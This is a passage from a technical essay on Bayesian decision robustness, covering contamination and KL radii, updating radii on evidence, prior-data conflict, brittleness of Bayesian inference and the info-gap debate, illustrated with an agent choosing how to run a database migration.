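The percentages in the middle column range from 0.41 to 12, but the priors on the right are very similar, with the probability of no backup always between 2.1 and 2.5 per cent. Trimming and contamination with a fixed ratio of faults even lead to the same prior. That prior is a 12 per cent error under trimming, which has to remove 12 points of probability to reach it, and a 1.5 per cent error under contamination, which has to add only 1.5 points. Someone who finds a radius hard to interpret can instead ask whether the prior at which the best act changes is plausible.

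### When the radius requires a search

The closed forms exist because the worst expected gap changes in a simple way as ε grows. When it doesn't, one can compute the worst case for any fixed ε and search for the largest ε at which the act is still best.

Jansen and Schollmeyer take this approach in their paper. The slides by Jansen and Rodemann, which follow the paper closely, define the neighbourhood as a box in which each state's probability may rise or fall by up to ε, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. This box is not formed by mixing π0 with another distribution, so Δ/(Δ+M) does not give their radius, and their contamination need is not a share of contamination in the sense used here.

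Their algorithm finds the radius by *bisection*, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. For each rival, a linear program finds the prior in the box that minimises the chosen act's expected gap. If the smallest of these gaps is zero or more, the act is still best and the radius is at least the midpoint, so the search continues in the upper half. Otherwise it continues in the lower half. The algorithm stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance and returns the lower end, so it may underestimate the radius but not overestimate it. For the migration, fourteen halvings narrow the interval to less than a hundredth of a percentage point and require 28 small linear programs.

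Bisection works because the neighbourhoods are nested. Every prior in a small box is also in every larger one, so an act that fails at one ε fails at every larger ε. Bisection also works for any other nested family of neighbourhoods if one can compute the worst case at a fixed ε.

Even for the box, a single linear program can find the contamination need without bisection, because the limits on each state's probability are linear in both the prior and ε. Minimising ε gives 0.41 per cent for T and 46 per cent for H.

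With three states, the box is the same as the total variation neighbourhood, because every event of interest is either a single state or all states but one. With four or more states, the box is larger. If four states have probability 25 per cent each, a box of 5 per cent allows 30, 30, 20 and 20, which raises the combined probability of the first two by ten percentage points. The radius for the box can therefore be smaller than the total variation radius, so analysts who report "5 per cent" should specify which they mean.

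### Kullback–Leibler divergence and tilting

Finding a KL radius requires searching over only one unknown, the constant λ, however many states there are. Watson and Holmes proved that the worst prior at a given divergence comes from *exponential tilting*, which reweights the states by exp(λ × loss). λ is zero at π0 and grows with the size of the neighbourhood.

The proof turns the limit on the divergence into a penalty, so the worst prior maximises its expected loss minus 1/λ times its divergence from π0. Because the divergence is an average of logarithms, the loss can move inside the logarithm as a factor exp(λ × loss) that multiplies π0. The worst prior then minimises its divergence from these tilted weights, which is smallest when the prior is proportional to them.

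To compare R with T, we define the loss in each state as T's utility minus R's. Watson and Holmes show that the divergence of a tilted prior from π0 is λ times the expected loss under that prior, minus log Z, where Z is the sum of the tilted weights before rescaling. When R and T tie, the expected loss is zero, so the divergence is −log Z. We therefore raise λ until they tie and then compute −log Z.

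In the migration, they tie when λ is about 0.00032. At that value, the three reference probabilities are multiplied by 0.994, 1.018 and 1.197, and Z is 0.9996. The radius is about 0.0004 *nats* (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The radius against H alone is 0.007 nats.

Another result from Watson and Holmes gives a quick estimate of the radius. The worst expected loss at first grows with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the loss, so λ is roughly Δ divided by the variance of the gap, and the radius is roughly Δ² divided by twice that variance. For R against T, this gives 0.00042 nats, close to the exact value of 0.00040. The estimate is less accurate for larger radii. For R against H, it gives 0.009 nats, while the exact value is 0.007.

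Watson and Holmes warn that when the factors are weights on simulated cases, the approximation deteriorates quickly as λ grows, because a few cases with high losses end up with most of the weight. The factors here range from 0.994 to 1.197, so this is unlikely to happen.

Plummer assigns each act the smallest KL divergence from the baseline at which that act becomes a Bayes act. This is the KL counterpart of the contamination need. It is 0.0004 nats for T and about 1.21 nats for H.

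With two states, the KL radius has a formula, so no tilting is needed. Plummer's example is a yes-or-no prediction in which both errors are equally bad, so the best answer changes when the probability of "yes" crosses one half. If the baseline probability of "yes" is η, the divergence needed to reach that point is ½ log(1/(4η(1−η))). At 99 per cent confidence, this is 1.61 nats.

In the first example, the agent was also 99 per cent confident that the database was a test copy. Deletion stopped being the best act once the probability that it was the production database reached 2 per cent. The divergence needed to raise that probability from 1 to 2 per cent is 0.02 log(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 log(0.98/0.99), or 0.0039 nats. This radius is about 400 times smaller than in the yes-or-no prediction because the losses are so unequal.

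Plummer's paper is about approximations to a target posterior and, unlike c, his tolerance limits how much an act can lose under that target before it counts as a failure. If π0 is both the target and the baseline and the tolerance is 3, switching from R to T is not a failure, since T is only 2.4 worse. Only switching to H is a failure, so R's radius rises from 0.0004 to 1.21 nats. Setting c = 3 raises R's contamination radius only from 0.43 to 0.96 per cent. Plummer's tolerance suits an agent whose approximation may drift away from a trusted posterior. When π0 itself is in doubt, the 2.4 figure is too, and c is the better choice.

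The KL radius is also related to how quickly sampling identifies the best act. Suppose an agent draws independent cases from π0 and picks the act that does best on average in the sample. Under some technical conditions, the probability that it picks the wrong act eventually shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, at a rate equal to the radius. Plummer derives this from Sanov's theorem, a standard result on how unlikely a random sample is to misrepresent its source. At 0.0004 nats, it takes about 2,500 further draws to reduce the probability of error by a factor of e (about 2.7). With only 1,000 draws, T would look better than R about 18 per cent of the time, even though π0 favours R. When the KL radius is small, a short simulation may therefore fail to identify the best act.

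### A slightly different prior

Suppose just one percentage point of the reference prior moves from the recoverable fault to the missing backup, so that it gives 90 per cent to a correct script, 7 per cent to a recoverable fault and 3 per cent to there being no backup. R's expected utility falls to 76.4, T's is 79.05, and T becomes the Bayes act.

T's advantage over R is 2.65, about the same as R's advantage over T under the original prior. But T's worst shortfall against R is only 20, in the state where the script is correct and testing it was unnecessary. The radius is 2.65/22.65, or 11.7 per cent, against R and 9.05/19.05, or 47.5 per cent, against H. T's overall radius is the smaller of the two, which is 27 times R's under the original prior. Nearly all of the difference between T's radius and R's comes from how much each act could lose to the other.

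With this prior, comparing the acts' worst cases separately also overstates how much contamination T can withstand. Jansen and colleagues point out that ranking acts by their lowest expected utility under contamination is equivalent to a 1952 rule by Hodges and Lehmann, which ranks each act by a weighted average of its expected utility and its utility in its worst state. By that rule, R never overtakes T, because T is higher on both measures, and T would lose only to H, at 47.5 per cent contamination. But the rule evaluates both R and T as if there were no backup, so it leaves out the priors under which the script is probably correct and testing it wastes time. Under those priors, R becomes the best act at 11.7 per cent.

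T's total variation radius is much smaller, as it tends to be for a cautious act: 2.65/580, or 0.46 per cent.

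## Recomputing the radius when evidence arrives

R's radius of 0.43 per cent applies before the agent has checked anything. Evidence changes both the probabilities of the states and how much an error in the prior matters.

### How the contaminated share changes

Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Let m0 be the probability that π0 gave to the evidence before it arrived, and mq the probability that q gave to it. Under the contaminated prior, the evidence had a probability of (1−ε)m0 + εmq, of which εmq comes from q. The *posterior*, meaning the probabilities after the evidence, is therefore also a mixture, and its contaminated share is

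εmq / ((1−ε)m0 + εmq).

Al-Labadi and Evans use this formula to study how sensitive conclusions are to the prior. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, where the evidence multiplies the odds of contamination by mq/m0. If ε is the probability that a configuration file is out of date, this is ordinary updating on whether to trust the file. Evidence that would be surprising if the file were right raises the probability that the file is wrong.

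Suppose the agent checks for a backup of the database. The check reports one with probability 0.99 if the script is correct or has a recoverable fault, and with probability 0.05 in the no-backup state, perhaps because it finds an old file that nobody can restore. Suppose also that the prior has 1 per cent contamination, all of it on the no-backup state. If the check reports a backup, the contaminated share falls to 0.05 per cent. If it reports none, the share rises to 25 per cent, because that result has probability 2.9 per cent under π0 and 95 per cent under q.

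### The radius after evidence

R is at least as good as T after the evidence if its expected gap under the posterior is zero or more. Normalizing the posterior doesn't change the sign of that gap, so the agent can skip that step. It multiplies the utility difference in each state by the likelihood there, recomputes Δ and M from the weighted differences, and uses Δ/(Δ+M) as before. The result is still a share of contamination in the original prior. The linear program for the contamination need uses the same weighted differences.

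Another dry run might pass with probability 0.95 if the script is correct, 0.30 if it has a recoverable fault and 0.95 in the no-backup state. These likelihoods differ from those of the earlier dry run. Here, the fault that destroys data appears only when the script writes to the live database, so the dry run can't detect it. If the dry run passes, multiplying R's differences from T (20, −55 and −560) by these likelihoods gives 19, −16.5 and −532. Δ is then 0.90 × 19 − 0.08 × 16.5 − 0.02 × 532 = 5.14, and the radius is 5.14/537.14, or 0.96 per cent. The pass more than doubles the radius, but only by making a recoverable fault less likely; the no-backup state, which limits the radius, is as probable as before or slightly more so.

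If the agent confirms a backup instead, the weighted differences are 19.8, −54.45 and −28. The worst state is now a recoverable fault, which gives an M of 54.45. Δ is 12.9, so the radius is 19.2 per cent.

| Evidence | Likelihoods | State that limits R's radius | Radius of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | No backup | 0.43% |
| Dry run passes | 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 | No backup | 0.96% |
| Backup confirmed | 0.99, 0.99, 0.05 | Recoverable fault | 19.2% |
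| Both | 0.94, 0.30, 0.05 | No backup | 36.2% |

The last row assumes that the two results are independent within each state, so their likelihoods multiply. The dry run adds half a percentage point to the radius on its own, but 17 points after the backup check, because by then a recoverable fault limits the radius. An agent that wants to make R safer should therefore check which state limits the radius before choosing a test. Whether the test is worth running is a separate question that depends on the whole plan.

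With a regret tolerance c, the agent adds c to each difference before weighting it. A tolerance of 1 raises the radius after the dry run from 0.96 to 1.12 per cent.

The 19.2 per cent radius depends on the likelihoods being right. If the check wrongly reports a backup one time in five, instead of one in twenty, the radius is 9.1 per cent. If it does so half the time, the radius is 2.7 per cent. If it looks at the wrong server and so reports a backup equally often whether or not one exists, the radius is back to 0.43 per cent, and repeating the check would not increase it.

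In *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) found the same asymmetry in a more general setting. As learning removes uncertainty about the parameter, the expected cost becomes insensitive to errors in the posterior but stays sensitive to errors in the likelihood.

An agent that doubts the check can put the neighbourhood around the posterior, as Watson and Holmes do. After the backup is confirmed, R's advantage over T is 13.3, its worst shortfall is again 560, and its radius is 2.3 per cent. This is far below 19.2 per cent because contaminating the posterior can put probability back on the no-backup state, which the check had nearly ruled out. The 19.2 per cent radius is appropriate if only the prior is in doubt, and the 2.3 per cent radius if the evidence may also be misleading.

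### When the data contradict the prior

Evidence can also shrink the radius, even if the best act stays the same. The agent that is certain a backup exists has a prior of 92, 8 and 0 per cent. R is 14 ahead of T, and the radius is 2.4 per cent. Suppose the check now finds no backup. That result had a probability of 1 per cent in both of the states the agent considers possible, so its posterior is the same as its prior and R is still 14 ahead. But the weighted differences are now 0.2, −0.55 and −532, and the radius has fallen to 0.026 per cent, about a ninetieth of what it was. A contamination of 1 per cent on the no-backup state would now make up 49 per cent of the posterior. An agent that looked only at its posterior would run the script without noticing the problem. A KL radius would not reveal it either, because it ignores ruled-out states.

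Statisticians call this a *prior-data conflict*, meaning that the data support values to which the prior gives little or no probability. Al-Labadi and Evans measured its effect by the largest possible value of mq/m0. In one example, the prior for a success rate was centred on 20 per cent and the data were 20 trials. With three successes, the largest ratio was 1.4, so a contamination of 1 per cent could make up at most 1.4 per cent of the posterior. With 17 successes, the largest ratio was about 46,000, and the same contamination could make up 99.8 per cent. That worst case puts all of q on the observed success rate, but a q spread widely around 50 per cent still gave a ratio of about 4,000, which turns 1 per cent into 97.6 per cent.

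They recommend checking for conflict between the prior and the data before drawing conclusions. The test computes the probability, under the prior, of seeing data at least as improbable as the data that arrived. That probability was 71 per cent for three successes and about 6 in a million for 17. It is 1 per cent for the agent whose backup check came back empty, so that agent should doubt its prior before it acts.

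The evidence is less of a problem if the agent starts with the original prior of 2 per cent on the no-backup state. When the check finds nothing, the probability of that state rises to 66 per cent and asking a human becomes the best act. Asking has a contamination radius of 49 per cent, because the errors that the evidence magnifies all favour it. Its total variation radius is much smaller, as is usual for a cautious act. It is only 1 per cent, because lowering the prior probability of no backup from 2 to 1 per cent makes testing on a copy as good as asking.

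The 2 per cent prior also limits the magnification. m0 is at least the prior probability of the best-fitting state times its likelihood, and mq is at most that likelihood. However much evidence arrives, the ratio mq/m0 therefore can't exceed 1 divided by that prior probability, or 50 in this case. If the best-fitting state has a prior of zero, the ratio has no such limit.

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) proves a related bound that also covers continuous unknowns. If the likelihood never exceeds 1, the total variation distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors, where Z is the probability of the evidence under one of the priors. When the likelihoods are scaled so that the largest equals 1, 2/Z is about 2.1 for the dry run and about 190 for the empty backup check under the certain prior. *A global Lipschitz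 stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) extends such results from small changes in the prior to changes of any size.

In Sprungk's bound, Z shrinks as data become more plentiful or more precise, so the posterior may become more sensitive to the prior. This is compatible with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which, under suitable conditions, posteriors from different priors converge on the truth. The theorem requires each prior to give some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. In a continuous space, a tiny region around the truth has almost no prior probability, so a very small change to the prior in total variation can remove all of it. The posterior from the altered prior then converges on something else, even though the original posterior converges on the truth.

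### When arbitrarily small errors matter

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) described the most extreme sensitivity of this kind in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They call inference *brittle* if arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the model can move a posterior value across its whole possible range. In their setting, each possible state of the world is a complete probability distribution for the data, so their prior covers both the prior and the likelihoods in the migration table.

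In one example, a statistician wants to estimate the mean of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, and has one reading, close to 0.5. The model has a parameter θ with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. When θ is near 0 or 1, the quantity is usually near θ. The estimate of the mean is 0.5 both before and after the reading.

A second model is the same except in a narrow gap around 0.5, where it divides the probability density by a billion for every θ below 0.999. Narrowing the gap brings the two models arbitrarily close in total variation, and before the reading they give almost the same estimate. But in the second model, a reading inside the gap is far less likely if θ is below 0.999 than otherwise, so such a reading moves that model's estimate to almost 1. In a mirror-image model, the same reading moves the estimate to almost 0.

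The longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018), gives conditions for this. Let α be the permitted error in the model, and suppose that readings have limited precision. If every possible reading has probability below α under every distribution in the model, then posterior values can range at least as widely as the original model allowed before any data, however many observations are made. The main theorem measures the error in the Prokhorov metric, which also counts small shifts in the readings as small errors. A version for total variation needs further conditions.

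The same thing can happen to a software agent. Suppose it records how long the dry run took to the nearest millisecond, and no single time has a probability above 0.01 per cent in any state. Lowering the probability of the observed time by at most 0.01 percentage points in each of the first two states makes that time impossible in them, so the posterior probability of no backup becomes 100 per cent. If the agent records only that the dry run passed, the likelihoods have to be wrong by about 20 percentage points, each in the direction worst for R, before T becomes better.

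A second theorem covers statisticians who fix some features of the prior exactly and leave the rest open. Owhadi and colleagues consider the unknown distribution of a quantity between 0 and 1. They fix the prior for the distribution's first k moments, which are the means of the quantity, its square, and so on up to its k-th power. The prior estimate of the mean is exactly one half, but with enough sufficiently precise data, the posterior estimate can be anything from 0 to 1, however large k is. The theorem requires that, for almost any values of the moments, some distribution makes the data arbitrarily improbable. It also requires that, with positive probability, some distribution with a mean close to the extreme leaves the data possible.

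For a single reading with precision δ, Owhadi and colleagues prove that the largest possible estimate is at least 1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)), where k is the number of fixed moments. With one moment, this guarantees that the largest estimate exceeds 0.9 once δ is about one millionth. With five, δ must be about 10⁻²³, far finer than the 16 or so digits that computers normally store. Since this is only a lower bound, brittleness with five moments could still occur at ordinary precision, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

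### Unrealistic priors, coarser data and restricted errors

One could object that nobody would hold a prior with a gap exactly where the data later fall. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst-case priors in a sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. They also argue that such priors show the directions in which inference is unstable and are not isolated oddities.

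Their argument uses a model that limits how much more probable the data can be under one distribution than under another. The statistician wants to know the probability that a quantity exceeds ¾ and knows only that its mean is expected to be ⅜. Before the data, this probability is at most 0.5. If the data are equally probable under all distributions, they are uninformative and the limit stays at 0.5. If their probabilities can differ from a reference value by a factor of up to 2 in either direction, the limit rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. The effect compounds when the factor applies to each data point separately, so a factor of only 1.1 raises the limit to 0.87 after ten data points and above 0.9999 after fifty. Data are informative only if they are more probable under some distributions than others, and these differences also magnify errors.

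This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. An out-of-date configuration file was wrong before the dry run began, so its error can't depend on how many milliseconds the run took. An agent has good reason to worry about errors that change the probability of a missing backup, but much less about a gap around one particular reading.

Inference is also much safer when there are only a few possible outcomes. In an example from Owhadi and colleagues, a bag contains 102 coins, one of which always lands on heads. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in ten flips. If the other coins are fair, the probability that this is the unusual one is about 0.91. If the others actually land on tails 51 per cent of the time, the correct probability is 0.93. A person who wrongly assumes that the bag holds 100 coins and that the ordinary ones are fair still calculates 0.91.

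Grouping continuous data can make them more like coin flips. In a discussion under a blog post also called *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel agreed that coarse enough groups restore robustness. However, the statistician may then no longer converge on the exact truth, no matter how much data arrive. They concluded that robust inference should use coarse models rather than very detailed ones, with the level of detail depending on the available information. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) notes that brittleness arises as the resolution of the data becomes infinitely fine. Whether coarsening gives robust inferences in general was still an open question at the time.

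Another remedy is to restrict the errors. Inference is robust if the prior is uncertain only in a few numbers, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. Sprungk's results also cover errors in the likelihood, but the size of such an error is the change in the likelihood's logarithm at the observed data. Dividing the density by a billion changes that logarithm by about 21 for almost every θ. The two results are compatible because the narrow gap is a large error on this scale but a tiny one in total variation.

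In practice, informative data often make the prior less important. In one example from *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference* (2026), the prior with the largest effect on the posterior left the predictions almost unchanged.

Owhadi and Scovel (2016), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, treated the data as random to avoid worst cases tailored to it. They asked whether a small change in the prior would substantially alter the distribution of posteriors when there are many observations. It can when the change is measured in total variation, but not when it is measured in KL divergence.

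The difficulty comes from priors that exclude the truth. Suppose one prior gives no probability to the region around the truth, and a second moves a share ε of that prior's probability there. The two are at most ε apart, but only the second can converge on the truth. The agent that is certain of a backup has the first kind of prior. If the database has no backup, no number of failed checks will change the agent's belief, but if 0.1 per cent of its prior were moved to the no-backup state, two independent failures would be enough. KL neighbourhoods avoid the problem only because they leave out errors of this kind, where the prior gives zero probability to the truth.

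In the comments on the blog post, the statistician Christian Hennig objected that Bayesians can avoid priors that exclude serious possibilities. Owhadi and Scovel agreed for cases where the range of possible parameters is bounded and the model includes the truth. They replied that if the model is wrong, even a smooth and reasonable-looking prior may not be robust.

### What this means for a coarse table

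A table with three states and pass-or-fail evidence is the favourable case, as long as no state has a prior of zero and no relevant state is missing. Its likelihoods should describe the result the agent would have recorded either way, such as whether the dry run passed, rather than every detail of the log. If the recorded result is rare in every state, small errors in its likelihoods can matter as much as errors in the prior.

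But each row of likelihoods and utilities in such a table is an average over many situations, and evidence can change the average. In the earlier case, the −500 for running the script without a backup averages 0 for unimportant data, with probability 3/4, and −2,000 for customer records, with probability 1/4. Suppose the agent finds a log entry that mentions billing. The likelihood of this entry is 0.1 if the data are unimportant, 0.9 if they are customer records, and 0.3 in the other two states.

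The average likelihood in the no-backup state is then also 0.3, so in the three-state table the log entry changes nothing. R still leads T by 2.4, and its radius is still 0.43 per cent. If the no-backup state is split in two, the log entry raises the probability of customer records, given no backup, from 25 to 75 per cent. The average utility of running the script with no backup falls to −1,500, and R is then 17.6 behind T. Before updating, the agent should therefore check whether the evidence distinguishes between situations the table merges, and split the state if their utilities differ greatly.

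## Judging whether a radius is too small

Whether the migration's radius of 0.43 per cent is too small depends on how wrong the prior is likely to be and how bad a wrong choice would be, so no single percentage separates fragile decisions from safe ones.

### The likely error in the prior

Suppose the 2 per cent probability of a missing backup comes from records of 500 past migrations, 10 of which hit a production database with no backup. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/500), or 0.63 percentage points. Testing on a copy (T) becomes better than running the script now (R) once the probability rises by 0.42 points, which is less than one standard error. There is about one chance in four that the true rate is that high. The agent would need about 4,500 records for 0.42 points to equal two standard errors.

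R may still be the right choice. An agent that maximises expected utility uses its average estimate of the rate, which is 2 per cent, and R is the best act at that rate. The small radius also does not mean that the agent should collect more records. By Felli and Hazen's measure, learning the exact rate would be worth only about half a unit of utility on average, while learning whether this particular database has a backup would be worth about 11.

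Watson and Holmes offer a way to make the same comparison when the standard error has no simple formula. Their method uses the random reweighting from their vaccine example and counts how often the chosen act stays best. A parameter α controls how far the weights stray from the reference distribution and works much like a number of past cases. T beats R in about a quarter of the draws when α is 500, and in about one in forty when α is 5,000.

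Standard errors cover only sampling error. They leave out the chance that the 500 migrations were of a different kind, or that the agent's information about this database is out of date. For these errors, the analyst can compare the radius with how often the source is wrong. If an audit finds that one configuration file in a hundred is out of date, that rate is more than twice R's radius of 0.43 per cent. But this radius assumes that the backup is missing whenever the file is out of date. If the backup is missing in at most one in ten of those cases, the radius is 2.2 per cent, which is larger than the error rate. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of mistakes a bad source causes should use the smaller radius.

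### The cost of a wrong choice

With a regret tolerance c of 5, R's radius rises to 1.3 per cent. This is the smaller of the two values of (Δ+c)/(Δ+M), which are 7.4/562.4, or 1.3 per cent, for T and 2.9 per cent for asking a human (H). Pierce and Folks call an act that stays within such a tolerance "ϵ-Bayes".

If a loss of up to 5 units is acceptable, R remains good enough until the probability of no backup reaches 3.3 per cent, which is two standard errors above the estimate from the 500 records. The decision is fairly secure at that tolerance, although it is fragile if any loss matters.

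The tolerance should therefore correspond to something the user understands. In this example, an unnecessary test reduces utility by 20 units. If those units are minutes of delay, c = 5 means the user would accept losing five minutes on average. It helps to report Δ and M as well as their ratio. At contamination ε, R can lose at most 562.4ε − 2.4 units to T, which is 3.2 units at 1 per cent. If every utility were a thousand times larger, that loss would be 3,200 units, but the radius without a tolerance would still be 0.43 per cent.

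Stanca measures loss differently, by how fast the value of the whole decision problem changes as the prior moves towards another prior in some chosen set. If a single act is best under the original prior, the calculation needs only that act's expected utility under the two priors. When the set contains every prior over the three states, the figure for R is 581.6, the drop from its expected utility of 81.6 to −500. Each percentage point of contamination can therefore change the value by up to 5.8 units. The figure for T is 19, under the slightly different prior that makes T the best act.

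These are changes in value, which the agent may be unable to avoid. Suppose the list also includes a fire at the data centre, which has a negligible probability and gives every act a utility of −1,000. Stanca's figure for R rises from about 582 to 1,082, but the radius stays the same because no other act would have done better in the fire. Stanca's measure is useful for deciding whether to buy insurance or keep reserves, but someone choosing between R and T needs the regret.

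Stanca's measure has no natural cutoff either, since multiplying all the utilities by ten makes it ten times larger. Stanca uses it only to compare agents who have the same utility function and expect the same value from their best acts. In one comparison, one investor models a risky asset with a normal distribution and another uses a heavier-tailed one. The second investor is more robust by this measure, but by less than 1 per cent. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, proposed an index for choices that vary continuously, such as an estimate. The index is the fastest rate at which the best choice changes as the prior changes. They consider a decision robust if the index is not too large, but they don't give a cutoff.

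### When the number misleads

A radius may be very small because a rival act hardly differs from the chosen one. Suppose the agent could also run the script with more detailed logging, which lowers the payoff by 0.1 units if the script is correct and raises it by 0.89 units otherwise. R's advantage over this version is 0.001 and its worst shortfall is 0.89, so its radius drops to 0.11 per cent. The agent can ignore this small radius, because choosing the wrong version would always lose less than one unit.

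A near-copy lowers the radius only if its small costs and benefits almost cancel out under π0. Suppose the agent runs the script 99 times in 100 and otherwise tests it first. Each gap between this policy and R is a hundredth of the gap between T and R, so Δ and M shrink by the same factor and the radius is again 0.43 per cent. A regret tolerance larger than a near-copy's M removes that near-copy from the calculation.

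An extreme outcome also makes the radius tiny, but it does so by making M large. Suppose someone adds a state, with a probability of one in a million, in which the script destroys all of the company's data. R has a utility of −1,000,000 in that state and T has 60. R is still ahead of T on average, by 1.4, but M is now about a million, so the radius is 1.4 in a million. T becomes the better act if the state's true probability is 2.4 in a million instead of one, and no realistic set of records would be enough to distinguish those two probabilities.

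This may be a sensible warning or the result of an overactive imagination, and the radius is the same either way. Comparing it with the trimming radius helps. The trimming radius falls only from 12 to 7 per cent, because trimming cannot raise a tiny probability by much. A large difference between the two radii means the result depends on one rare state, and the analyst can then ask whether anything about the script makes that state possible. If someone can imagine an equally remote disaster that testing would cause, T's radius will be tiny too, and neither radius will help with the choice.

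Watson and Holmes check this by sorting the outcomes from worst to best and plotting how much of the expected loss has accumulated at each point. In their breast cancer example, roughly the worst 10 per cent of outcomes drove the expected losses. In the migration, the no-backup state has a probability of 2 per cent but accounts for 72 per cent of R's expected extra loss over T, counting only the states where R does worse.

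A large radius can also mislead. Suppose whoever filled in the table entered −5 instead of −500 for running the script without a backup, perhaps by using the figure for restoring a backup. R's radius would then be 15.9 per cent, 37 times the correct value.

| Case | Radius of R | Worst shortfall in the table (M) | Radius with c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0.43% | 560 | 1.3% |
| Near-copy added | 0.11% | 0.89 | 1.3% |
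| One-in-a-million disaster added | 0.00014% | 1,000,060 | 0.00064% |
| −500 entered as −5 | 15.9% | 65 | 22.4% |

The tolerance solves only the near-copy problem. It cannot correct a wrong utility or help when every act on the list is bad.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, avoids that last problem by setting a minimum acceptable outcome and measuring how wrong the estimate can be before an act falls short of it. If the required expected utility is 70, R can withstand 2.0 per cent contamination and T 47.9 per cent. If it is 80, R can withstand 0.28 per cent, while T falls short even if the prior is exactly right. T is the more robust act if the user requires less than about 79.1, and R is if the user requires more.

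People have applied info-gap decision theory in engineering, conservation and finance, often when they know very little. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued for years that it cannot do what they want in such cases. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* sets out the formal part of the argument by showing that info-gap robustness is the same as a well-known measure called the radius of stability, and that both are instances of Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) argued that a radius of this kind describes only the neighbourhood of the estimate, so it is unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which possibilities are more likely. An online *guided tour* of the dispute compares this to optimisation, where the highest point nearby may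 not be the highest point overall.

Ben-Haim replied that info-gap is not a worst-case analysis. The worst case over unlimited possibilities may be infinitely bad, which gives no guidance. An info-gap analyst instead chooses the act that secures a good enough outcome over the widest range of errors. The disagreement is partly about words, since info-gap does take the worst case within each neighbourhood but doesn't fix the neighbourhood's size in advance.

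Other defenders say that a poor estimate may still be the best one available, so knowing how far off it could be is useful. The conservation biologist Mark Burgman, who used info-gap to plan the protection of an endangered parrot, valued it as a disciplined way to explore the speculations that people make anyway. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, a reply to Burgman, repeats that an analysis around an estimate doesn't account for the size of the whole range of possibilities. Sprenger took a middle position in a 2011 paper quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). He thought working from a single estimate was a great practical simplification, but much depended on whether the estimate was reasonable.

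The objection applies to the robustness radius too, though with less force. Even a small contamination can put probability on the most remote state in the list, so the radius takes distant outcomes into account, but it doesn't cover distant priors. Suppose the 2 per cent was a guess and the probability of no backup could be anything, with the other two states keeping their relative probabilities. R is then the best act below 2.4 per cent, T from there to 49 per cent, and H above that. T is never more than 14 units behind the best act, whereas R can be 570 behind. The radius of 0.43 per cent indicates that R is fragile, but an analyst would have to look at the whole range to see how well T performs.

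Sniedovich's criticism matters most when a radius looks reassuring. If the prior is a made-up number, a radius of 10 per cent is only a distance from that number. An agent with no evidence for its prior should examine the whole range it considers possible before relying on any radius.

Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, finds a gap in the theory behind many rules for choosing under uncertainty, including info-gap. These rules use a set of probabilities, and all of them need an account of how large the set should be. Bradley notes that theorists have mostly left open whether its size reflects the evidence or the decision-maker's attitude. Insurers face this question when deciding how much capital to hold against hurricanes. One assessment of the industry's methods drew on 972 models, while a leading modelling firm uses 13 for its preferred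 forecast. The most cautious rule holds enough capital for the worst forecast in the set, so adding a model either raises the requirement or leaves it unchanged.

### Higher stakes and wider sets of beliefs

The decision theorist Brian Hill separates the evidence for a probability from the agent's attitude to relying on it. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) begins with a governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby crops. Experts disagree somewhat, but a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 seems representative, and the governor approves the factory. The next proposal is to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The probability that pollen reaches other farms is the same, but the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times larger. An agent that maximises expected utility has to approve the maize too. Hill thinks the governor may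 reasonably refuse, because an estimate can be good enough for the first decision and not for the second.

Hill represents confidence by a series of nested sets of priors. The smallest set contains the priors that fit all the agent's beliefs, including tentative ones, and the larger sets contain every prior that fits the beliefs the agent holds more firmly. A *cautiousness coefficient* assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. Hill (2019) mentions in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* that the sets can be contamination neighbourhoods of different sizes around one prior, in which case the coefficient determines the size ε for each decision.

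This makes the threshold for the robustness radius depend on the stakes. A user might require a radius of at least 0.1 per cent for a migration on a hobby project and at least 5 per cent for one on a hospital's records. If all the utilities are larger by the same factor for the hospital, R's radius is 0.43 per cent in both cases, which is large enough for the hobby project but too small for the hospital.

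What happens after a failure depends on the decision rule used with the sets. One version requires an act to beat its rival under every prior in the set. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) describes the agent's preference as indeterminate if its confidence doesn't match the stakes, so the agent needs another way to choose. In the 2013 version, the agent ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the set, so it always has a ranking. That version defines an act's stakes as its worst possible consequence, which makes it vulnerable to far-fetched disasters. The one-in-a-million state shrinks R's radius and also raises the radius that R needs.

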